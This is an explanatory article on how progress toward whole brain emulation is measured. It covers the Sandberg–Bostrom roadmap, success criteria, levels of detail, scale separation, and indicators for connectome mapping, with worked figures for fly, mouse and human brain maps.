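# Measuring progress toward whole brain emulation: indicators, forecasts and their use in policy

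## What brain emulation is and why its progress is measured

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology in which a computer model of a particular brain behaves as that brain does because it reproduces the brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. No one has emulated the brain of any animal. Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of a few very small brains, filmed activity across most of another, and run a crude model with one unit for every neuron in a human brain. Measuring progress means quantifying how far these partial results are from a working emulation, and repeating the measurement as they improve.

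### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, and incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron meets another, and there the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. One neuron may have synapses with thousands of others. The strength of those synapses changes with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of learning.

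The exceptions matter for measurement. Some junctions between neurons pass current directly, without a chemical messenger. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, only a few neurons seem to spike. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that the worm has about 300 neurons and genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act far from any synapse. A wiring diagram of the worm omits these signals.

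Modellers represent each neuron with an equation whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, set such things as how fast the cell recovers after a spike and how strong each synapse is. Maximilian Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters or more. A computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons of this kind, several times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has. Modellers lacked the biological data to set the parameters then, and they mostly still do.

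### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator runs another machine's software by reproducing that machine's low-level operations. They also gave a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

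A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is hard to apply to brains because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the real brain might have taken.

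Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

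A million-word diary is too small to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. Schons notes that a human-scale model run at Fudan University in 2024 used an average of 600 synapses per neuron, which he puts at five to ten times too few. At the low end of his estimate, 3,000 synapses per neuron, a brain with 86 billion neurons has about 260 trillion synapses. The diary has perhaps six million characters, so each character would have to determine more than 40 million synapses. It also follows that testing on familiar material cannot distinguish a simulation from an emulation, because both do well on it.

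Even specialists use "simulation" and "emulation" loosely. Schons writes in one essay that language models are not brain simulators, but in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* calls them widely successful brain simulation models. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) is about emulation, despite its title. Only the strict distinction is useful for measurement, where a simulation matches some of the brain's outputs and an emulation reproduces what causes them.

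"Whole" also has to be defined. In the October 2025 preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues counted a model as whole-brain if it included at least 90% of the neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of the finished report, raised this to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model with 92% of the neurons would meet the first definition but not the second. It is harder still to decide how much detail inside each neuron is enough and what would count as success.

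### What an emulation requires

The 2008 roadmap lists three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. The three in the 2025 report are recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and modelling. Together, the lists cover four tasks: mapping the structure, recording the activity, turning both into a model, and running it.

The standard tool for mapping a brain is the electron microscope, which forms images with electrons instead of light and can resolve single synapses in slices of preserved brain a few tens of nanometres thick. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome.

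Calcium imaging can record more neurons at once than any other method, about a million in a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens when it fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The glow changes too slowly to show every spike.

Because recording needs a living animal and mapping destroys the brain, the ideal is to record from an animal first and slice its brain afterwards. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that align a recording and a map from the same individual as exceptionally rare. Modellers need some recordings to set a model's parameters and others, held back, to test the result. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped that a good enough scan might reveal most of what each neuron does, though they listed this among their main uncertainties. Inferring what neurons do from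 a scan is still an unsolved problem, so recording is now a separate item on the list.

Physical limits may prevent researchers from ever recording every neuron in a mammal's brain. The plan is to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply that knowledge to larger brains where only the structure is available. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the post announcing the finished report, calls faithful emulation of small brains the necessary first step toward larger ones. Much of any forecast about human brain emulation therefore depends on research in animals such as flies and fish.

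### The five organisms

Zanichelli and colleagues track five organisms, chosen because most of the relevant research uses them. The counts and volumes below are theirs. The densities are the counts divided by the volumes, using the midpoint where they give a range.

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Neurons per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | not comparable |
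| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 | 1.3 million |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 | 3.5 million |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 | 160,000 |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | 70,000 |

The volume given for the worm is that of its whole body, a cylinder about 1 mm long and 0.05 mm across, because its neurons are spread along its length.

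A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain and about 11,000 times the volume. Extrapolating the cost of a mouse project from a fly project therefore gives an estimate about twenty times higher if cost scales with volume than if it scales with neuron count.

The table is not ordered by difficulty either. Sceptics point out that the worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm. Schons replies that the worm is hard to record because it bends and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow. The best recordings capture about half its neurons, against roughly 80% brain coverage in the larval zebrafish. This is a fair answer about recording, but it concedes the sceptics' main point that a connectome alone would not be enough.

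### The 2007 workshop and the 2008 roadmap

The effort to measure progress toward WBE goes back to a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the university, invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology to work out what would have to happen before WBE became feasible. The participants set aside ethics, personal identity and economics. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both of the institute, then combined an earlier white paper with the participants' suggestions and published the roadmap in 2008 as a first draft for others to correct.

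Its introduction states that emulation appears to have a well-defined goal, whereas for artificial intelligence "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". People still repeat this claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, contrasts scanning resolution and simulation speed with ambiguous capability benchmarks.

The claim is about half right. Scanning resolution and computing speed have units, and researchers can count the neurons they record, but these only measure what goes into an emulation. Emulation is, if anything, behind AI in measuring whether the finished system works. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that their field has no standard evaluation criteria, and they cite ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark from 2009, as the example to follow. The end point is also unclear, since the roadmap's estimates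 of the computing needed for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom responded to that spread by proposing bounds. For each level of detail, they would estimate the scanning, storage and computing required, extrapolate the trends to find the earliest date at which a given budget would cover them, and refine the estimate as better information came in. As an invented example, suppose a level of detail needs 10^18 operations per second, the budget buys 10^15 today, and computing per dollar doubles every two years. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, so the budget would not cover the computing for about twenty years. If experiments later show that 10^17 is enough, the gap falls to 100 and the wait to about thirteen years. Both figures are lower bounds rather than predictions, because emulation also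 requires brain scans, which cheaper computing does not provide.

The roadmap also borrowed from *Falsifiable design* (Szabo, 2007), a blog post that the computer scientist Nick Szabo published three months before the workshop. Szabo asked how anyone could evaluate a technology that nobody can yet build. He started from patent law, which requires inventors to describe an invention well enough for another engineer to make it. Designers of far-off technologies cannot do that, so Szabo proposed a lighter duty. They must describe the design well enough for others to run a series of experiments that would lead to a working device if they succeeded and would show that the design probably cannot work if they failed. They must also map the uncertainties. Szabo thought no one should base an important decision on a proposal that lacked these things. He expected more of designs that depend on chemistry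 or biology than of software, because such designs are much less predictable.

The biggest question for emulation is whether there is scale separation, meaning a level below which modellers can leave out finer detail without changing the behaviour that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating small neural systems at several resolutions and comparing each emulation with the original. They accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no such level exists.

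This partly meets Szabo's standard, but when a model fails at one level of detail, a defender of emulation can always call for a model at the next level down. Finer levels need far more computing, which limits how far this defense can go. Anyone tracking progress should record the level at which each failure occurred and how much more computing the next level would need.

### The 2014 model and the 2025 report

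*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) turned the idea of bounds into a probability distribution for when emulation will arrive. In the model, emulation arrives once there is enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, a scanner that can handle a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working emulation. The median date was 2064, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly attributes to the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since many of the inputs were his own guesses. He still thought the trends were worth watching, even for people who doubt that emulation will ever work, because adapting to it could take decades.

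The next survey of the whole field was the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. According to Schons's project page for the report, it began when he and Isaak Freeman set out in November 2024 to write an article and found that they had no basis for half their claims. The preprint followed in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026, with 24 public datasets.

The report has five authors. Niccolò Zanichelli, a computational biologist, and Schons are joint first authors. Freeman is a doctoral candidate at MIT, Philip Shiu built a model of the fruit fly brain at UC Berkeley, and Anton Arkhipov has led work on mouse brain models at the Allen Institute in Seattle. The funders were the Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute according to the preprint, but Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute and MxSchons GmbH according to Schons's page. The authors declare as competing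 interests that Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems PBC and that Schons owns MxSchons GmbH, which coordinated the project and administered the money. They used large language models to search the literature, draft some sections and extract data from papers, and say they checked the output.

Shiu and Arkhipov have built brain models of the kind the report grades. The report is also partly a recruiting document, since its authors hope to attract people to a field that they put at fewer than 500. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, and publishing the data was the right remedy, but the numbers need checking. For example, the largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of a brain volume of 1.5 million mm³. The preprint's main text gives that percentage, but one of its tables gives 0.000001%, which is about seventy times too low.

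Regular tracking is still only a proposal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists a trend-tracking organisation among the projects that a million dollars or more could pay for. Whoever does the tracking will first have to specify which brain is to be emulated, at what level of detail, and what test would count as success. Then they can measure each capability in a stated unit and combine the results into a forecast, which will depend on whichever capability arrives last. They will have to update the forecast, and sometimes the indicators, as data come in. Funders and governments then have to decide how to respond.

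## Fixing the target: success criteria, levels of detail and milestones

Any estimate of how far away emulation is depends on the chosen end point, because the same data can meet one goal and fall far short of another. Neuroscientists have completed a wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain, but they have barely started on a model that remembers what one particular fly had learned.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper about brain-like computer chips, defines simulation relative to a model of the target. A system simulates the target if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's states. The paper's example is a forest fire on a grid, where each cell is empty, unburned or burning, and a burning cell ignites its neighbours and then becomes empty. A computer running these rules simulates the forest relative to a model of where the fire is, but not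 relative to a model that also includes wind. Linssen and Koene (2025) make a similar point about brains in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, arguing that no real system has a built-in level of description and that modellers choose one to suit what they want to predict.

### Success criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible meanings of success in ascending levels. The table below lists their requirements, and its last column gives one way to check each.

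| Rung | Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects of a given size, with their properties and interactions | Share of object types described |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the brain | Volume scanned at a stated resolution |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has an entry | Share of objects identified |
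| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking | Comparison with recordings from several animals |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Behavioural and learning tests |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills | Comparison with the original and with other individuals |
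| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job | A trial in the role |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's | None agreed |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person | None agreed |

The parts list, scan and database are the easiest to measure, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not count them as emulations. Emulation begins at rung 3, where the wording is much looser. Two teams could disagree about whether the same model's range of activity is "substantial". Rung 4 requires the full range of behaviour, which testers can only sample because no one has a list of everything a fly can do.

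Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a simple test of individual emulation, which is to train an invertebrate before scanning it and then check whether the emulation keeps the trained responses. Suppose researchers train each of 20 flies to avoid one of two odours, chosen at random, and give the scans to modellers who do not know which odour each fly was trained to avoid. If each model chose at random, the chance of all 20 avoiding the right odour would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence that the models had kept one memory from each fly, but not that they had kept any others.

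A poor model can meet the requirement that it be closest to its own original. If a model's activity has a correlation of 0.3 with the original fly's and 0.2 with every other fly's, it passes but accounts for only 9% of the variation in the original's activity, since 0.3 squared is 0.09. Anyone using this criterion should also set a minimum score.

Sandberg and Bostrom set aside all of rung 6 as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. This seems right for consciousness and personal identity. They think even an exact material copy of a brain might not count as the same person, in which case no measurement of the copy could settle the matter. Social role, however, could be tested by giving an emulation a job or by asking people who knew the original to try to tell the two apart. But a good simulation might also pass these tests, so passing would be weak evidence that anyone had emulated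 a brain.

The field has still not settled on a criterion. At a second Oxford meeting in May 2023, recorded in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Randal Koene discussed variable success criteria, and Sumner Norman of Caltech distinguished weak, moderate and strong versions of emulation, with consciousness included in the strong one. The project that came second in a participant vote, winning $2,000, would emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, verify that the model had captured a memory, and establish metrics for harder cases. Its proposers estimated that it would cost between $550,000 and just under $1 million.

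Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* offers a more usable standard for the worm *C. elegans*. The model should respond as a real worm would when someone pokes it or shines a light on it, and it should keep behaving like a worm instead of accumulating errors. This standard belongs at rung 3 or 4, depending on how many disturbances the testers try, and does not require the model to match any one worm.

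A criterion should also measure how closely an emulation resembles the original, not how well it performs. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. A model that reads better than the original has failed that part of the test.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their levels from a list that John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. From level 5 onward, each level includes everything in the previous one.

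| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as connected modules |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
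| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part of the cell |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins are joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

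Coarse models need far less computing and data than fine-grained ones, but they require more understanding, because the modeller must know what a whole brain region computes.

An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything neurons compute. The roadmap's acknowledgements list only 13 participants, so the poll reflects the opinion of a small group, several of them philosophers or economists.

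The group also agreed that a scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, and an image must be several times finer than that to follow them. A scan at this resolution is enough to trace the wiring for a level 4 model, but it does not show the ion channels of level 5 or the chemical concentrations of level 6, because electron microscopes reveal little about chemistry. The poll's two answers are therefore consistent only if researchers can work out a neuron's chemistry from its shape or measure it some other way. An indicator that counts cubic millimetres scanned at this resolution does not measure progress toward either.

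In a much larger and more recent poll on a related question, *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists where the brain stores long-term memories. Of these, 70.5% agreed that the basis is mainly the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses, not molecular detail. But a majority also said that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring at least some types and locations of individual biomolecules, so the survey does not clearly support level 4.

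The two answers can both be right, since "mainly" allows some role for molecules, but together they make it hard to cite the survey in support of any one level of detail. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents held a view near the median. Response rates were also low, at 12% among memory specialists and 7% among other neuroscientists.

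### Scale separation

The level of detail an emulation needs depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behavior can be predicted without simulating the smaller scales. Opinion polls cannot settle this. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, where physicists can predict how the light grows and fades without following each atom. Computers also have scale separation, since a programmer can ignore the currents inside the chip. Turbulent fluids do not, because no one can predict the large eddies exactly without simulating the small ones.

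The condition can be written with the rule f, which moves a brain from one state x to the next under inputs I. Let h(x) be a coarse description of the state, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. The coarse level is enough if, for any two detailed states x₁ and x₂,

h(x₁) = h(x₂) implies h(f(I, x₁)) ≈ h(f(I, x₂)),

where ≈ means that any difference is within the brain's own noise. In words, two brains that look the same at the coarse level must go on looking the same, whatever differences there are underneath.

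Two synapses of equal strength can contain different proteins. If they respond alike to every sequence of spikes, the modeller can ignore the proteins. If one weakens after a rapid burst and the other does not, strength alone is too coarse a description. The modeller could then simulate the proteins, or add one variable for how much recent activity has weakened the synapse. The extra variable takes far less computation, but there has to be a limit on such additions. Linssen and Koene assume between 10 and 1,000 variables for each component, and note that a cell model with enough variables is really a protein model. Anyone recording a success at level 4 should therefore also record the number of variables per neuron.

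Some findings suggest that fine detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. The result is a problem for models that average over groups of neurons, but not for level 4 models, which include every neuron.

Milinkovic and Aru make a more general objection, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises. They hold that brain processes, from ion channels up to whole-brain rhythms, are so tightly coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. If they are right, a level 4 model may well leave out something essential. But level 5 models already include ion channels. To rule out emulation, they would have to show that the detail below ion channels also matters and that no feasible model could summarise its effects.

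Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if there were no level of detail at which modellers could stop, models of particular circuits could still be useful to biologists. But none would become an emulation, because processes at finer levels would keep changing what happened at the modelled level. Scans would still get cheaper and recordings larger, which would advance neuroscience without bringing emulation any closer.

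The answer may also depend on the success criterion. A model that only has to reproduce falling asleep and waking up can probably omit details needed to reproduce a particular animal's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation need only reproduce the functions relevant to the chosen level, so researchers who claim to have found scale separation should name the functions they tested.

A stated level of detail should come with a list of the kinds of cell and signal included, because a model could be very detailed about neurons and still omit other cells and signals that travel outside synapses. At the 2023 workshop, Renaud Jolivet argued that modellers neglect glia, the non-neuronal cells that he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Barry Bentley reported that a synapse connects only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of this is expected,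 since a third neuron can drive both. His stronger evidence is that most receptors for the worm's chemical signals are on cells that have no synapse from the cell releasing the signal.

### Milestones

The roadmap's milestones fall into two phases. Researchers first develop the methods and find out which level of detail is enough, then apply a working pipeline to larger and larger brains. The milestones differ a good deal in how one can track them.

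| Milestone | What it requires | How to track it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth models | Neural systems whose workings are already known, for checking scans and models | Number of systems |
| Appropriate level | Finding where scale separation occurs | Result for each system and level tested |
| Function from structure | Showing that scans reveal all relevant functional properties | Prediction error for each property |
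| Complete inventory | Every component of a neural system, with its properties | Share of components measured |
| Automated pipeline | Tissue in, working model out, with little human help | Hours of human work per neuron |
| Partial emulation | A working model of one scanned circuit, such as a retina | Dated event, with a test |
| Worm, insect, mouse, large mammal and human emulation | A working model of each whole brain | Dated event, with a test |

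Most of the first phase consists of continuous quantities. Even the date of a "complete" inventory depends on whether 90% or 99% counts as complete. It is better to publish the percentage each year and let readers choose the threshold.

The date of an emulation is only as reliable as the test used to decide that it has been achieved. The median respondent to the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected emulation of the worm around 2045, the mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Without an agreed test by 2045, no one will be able to say whether the first of these forecasts was right. People tracking progress also need to separate emulations from what Sandberg and Bostrom call an organism simulation, a model of a whole animal built from data about its species and not from the scan of an individual. Readers of a press release could easily mistake one for an emulation.

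The order of the milestones is also uncertain. The worm comes first because it is eutelic, meaning that every adult has the same set of cells. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that a more complex invertebrate might be emulated before it, which now looks quite possible because the worm is so hard to record from.

The milestones also don't show how much work remains, because methods that succeed in a fly may not work in a mammal. Measures of progress based on neuron counts depend on the scale used. A fly has 0.00016% as many neurons as a human. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, going from the worm's 300 neurons to the fly's 140,000 covers 32% of the distance to a human, and reaching the mouse covers 63%. Someone who emulated a fly could therefore honestly report either 0.00016% or 32%.

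### The minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues instead define a "minimal brain emulation" by listing what a model must contain to count as an emulation at all.

| Item | Minimum | What is still vague |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Approximately all | How close to all |
| Wiring | Constrained by an accurate map of synapses | The permitted error rate |
| Cell types | Diversity represented | How many types |
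| Neuron model | At least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without a shape | Which properties the unit must have |
| Timing | The timescale of spikes | What to do about neurons that do not spike |

This is roughly level 4 of the roadmap with a complete connectome added. The report also grades models on plasticity (how synapses change with experience) and neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave), but neither is on the minimum list. A model whose synapses never change could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation of a fly, although it could not learn and so could never reach rung 4.

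The list also doesn't cover whether the model behaves like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues state in the preprint that meeting the minimum does not make a model faithful. Faithfulness is a separate measure of how well the model's predictions match the biological brain. A model could have every neuron and synapse and still produce nonsense because its synapses have the wrong strengths, while a statistical model with no neurons might predict the next second of brain activity very well.

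Separating the two is sensible, but the name is unfortunate. An emulation is supposed to reproduce what causes the brain's activity, and a model with the wrong synaptic strengths does not. The preprint describes the minimum as what a model needs to be a candidate for faithful emulation, and "candidate" would have been the better word. This could soon matter for the fly, since models already cover its whole adult brain and predict responses in its feeding and grooming circuits. If a team announces that such a model is an emulation, readers should ask for its fidelity scores as well as the list of components.

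### A template for an indicator

An indicator's definition needs enough detail for a stranger to recalculate it. The template below has seven fields, filled in for an example indicator, the share of human neurons in a proofread connectome.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Percent of neurons |
| Numerator | 104 fully proofread neurons |
| Denominator | About 86 billion neurons in an adult brain |
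| Organism | Human, adult, one individual |
| Counting rule | Count each neuron once, after proofreaders have checked all of it that lies inside the sample; do not add neurons from different individuals |
| Source | Preprint by Zanichelli and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Known bias | Overstates progress, because neurons continue beyond the edges of the sample and missed synapses do not lower the count |

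The result is 104 divided by 86 billion, or about 0.00000012%. The preprint reports about 16,000 identified cells in the cubic millimetre of human cortex that these neurons come from. Using that number as the denominator gives 0.65%, which is more than five million times higher. The larger figure is useful to the team correcting that sample, but a forecast of human emulation should be based on the smaller one. A careful tracker would also check whether all 16,000 cells are neurons.

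The rule against combining individuals exists because an emulation is of one brain. The original 1986 worm connectome was a composite and would not count, but later reconstructions from single worms would. Missed synapses are a problem even in finished maps. Linssen and Koene cite signs that the fruit fly larva connectome omits some connections, and they warn that such gaps could erase or distort an emulated person's memories.

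The largest reconstructed sample of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons, or 0.17% of the brain's 70 million. Proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons in the sample, so the mouse's figure under this counting rule is well below 0.17%.

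## Measuring brain scanning: volume, cost, accuracy and molecular detail

Most of the brain tissue that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses, including the mouse sample, has not yet been fully mapped. A single figure for the amount of tissue scanned would not show this, so tracking progress requires at least one indicator for each step between a dead brain and a connectome.

### From tissue to map

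The male fruit fly is a good worked example. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of its entire central nervous system, which consists of the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the insect version of a spinal cord. The preprint appeared in October 2025, and *Cell* published the paper in September 2026.

| Step | Indicator | Male fruit fly |
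|---|---|---|
| Fix and stain | Tissue too damaged to trace | A small number of cells, some at the edges |
| Slice and image | Volume, voxel size, microscope time | 0.082 mm³ at 8 × 8 × 8 nm; seven microscopes for 13 months |
| Align | Gaps between neighbouring pieces | Filled in by software |
| Trace and find synapses | Error rates | For synapses, precision 0.82 and recall 0.81 |
| Proofread | Neurons finished, hours of work | 166,691 neurons; 44 person-years |
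| Finished map | Synapses with both ends in finished neurons | 40.1% |

Fixing means soaking the brain in chemicals that preserve its structure, and staining makes cell membranes visible under the microscope. No later step can recover detail lost to a bad stain. The problem of staining a whole mouse brain evenly is still unsolved, and NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), the summary of a grant for mouse brain mapping, lists solving it among the advances needed for a full map.

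The fly team collected 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 512 nm³ each, or 0.082 mm³ in total. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months, or 7.6 microscope-years, so each covered about 0.011 mm³ a year. At that rate, one microscope would need about 41,000 years to image a mouse brain of 440 mm³. In a 2023 report cited by Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected 20 electron microscopes to image a mouse brain in about five years. That is 4.4 mm³ per microscope per year, about 400 times the fly team's speed. The fly team used a slow type of microscope that shaves the tissue away with a beam of ions, whereas newer machines scan with many electron beams at once. An imaging speed is therefore hard to interpret without the type of microscope and the voxel size.

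The alignment of imaged blocks deserves more attention. Michał Januszewski of Google Research, whose team helped to trace the fly's neurons, said that a little tissue is missing wherever two blocks meet. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, his team uses a generative AI model to make the tissue look continuous. This helps the tracing software, but a thin fibre that crosses a gap could be joined to the wrong fibre. Mapping teams should therefore publish the error rate at the seams as well as the average.

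Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two neurons into one. Progress trackers should record them separately, because software that rejects every doubtful join will make few merges but many splits.

The error rate also has to be given per length of fibre. Suppose the software makes one error every 10 mm on average, at random. A neuron with 1 mm of fibre then has a 90% chance of having no errors, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.90. A neuron with 100 mm of fibre would average about ten errors and have almost no chance of having none. Software that handles insect neurons very well can therefore still leave errors to correct in nearly every mammalian neuron.

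Proofreading times show the same effect. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The male fly's 44 person-years come to 32 minutes per neuron at 2,000 hours a year, close to Schons's figure for the fly. For the zebrafish larva, *Whole ZFish brain imaged at EM*, a post on the forum of the fly-mapping project FlyWire, gives an hour per neuron with software and 7 million hours for the whole brain by hand, or about 58 hours per neuron. The post's total of 5,000 days for 121,000 neurons at an hour each assumes someone working around the clock. At 2,000 hours a year, the same job takes 60 person-years.

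### How accurate a finished map is

Precision is the share of detected synapses that are real, and recall is the share of real synapses that the software detected. The software found 312 million synapses in the male fly. Its precision was 0.82, so about 56 million of these are false, and its recall was 0.81, so it missed about 60 million real ones. The two errors nearly cancel, so the total is probably about right even though almost a fifth of the detected synapses are false.

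News reports give very different sizes for this map. International Business Times reported more than 300 million connections, while *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gave 125 million. The larger figure is the number of synapses detected, 312 million. The smaller is almost certainly the number with both ends in proofread neurons, since these make up 40.1% of the synapses detected, or 125 million. The remaining synapses have at least one end on a fragment that no one has attached to a neuron. This is usually the receiving end, because 94% of sending sites belong to proofread neurons but only 42% of receiving sites do.

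A third count, 25.6 million, treats all the synapses from one neuron to another as a single connection. Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain* gave 50 million connections for the female fly brain finished in 2024. Most of the apparent sixfold advance from that figure to 300 million in two years probably comes from different ways of counting. The female map has 139,255 neurons, and the male map has only a fifth more, even with the nerve cord included.

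Berg and colleagues recommend the share of synapses with both ends in proofread neurons as the standard measure of completeness. This is a good choice because a modeller cannot use a synapse without knowing which two neurons it joins, but it does not account for synapses the software missed. Multiplying the fly map's share of 40.1% by the software's recall of 0.81 suggests that the map places only about 32% of the fly's real synapses between two known neurons.

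Connected neurons often share many synapses, so a map can miss some of them and still show the connection. If each synapse had an independent 32% chance of appearing, the map would miss a ten-synapse connection entirely only 2% of the time (0.68^10), but it would miss a two-synapse connection 46% of the time. The real risk is higher because all the synapses on a loose twig go missing together. Modellers who use synapse counts to set connection strengths will also set them too low, by amounts that vary from neuron to neuron.

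Researchers can also check a map against maps of other individuals. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male fly's neurons to cell types in earlier fly maps. They revised about 4% of the neurons in the 2024 female map, whereas an earlier comparison between two fly maps led to changes in over 44% of cell types. The drop is large enough to suggest that the maps are converging, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the first is a share of neurons and the second a share of cell types.

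### Where the maps stand in 2026

| Organism | Largest map | How much is finished | Finished whole brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | All of it | About ten |
| Fruit fly, adult | Brain and nerve cord | Essentially every traceable neuron | Three, two of them with the nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | Proofreading under way | None |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex; about 120,000 neurons, 523 million detected synapses | A small fraction of the neurons | None |
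| Human | 1 mm³ of cortex; about 16,000 identified cells | 104 neurons | None |

Mapping has advanced most this year in the fruit fly. In June, AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reported that a team led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton had published a complete wiring diagram of an adult female's central nervous system. A male's followed in September. International Business Times called it the second complete map of the species, which is correct for maps that include both the brain and the nerve cord. Counting the 2024 map of a female brain, which has no nerve cord, three fly brains have now been completely mapped.

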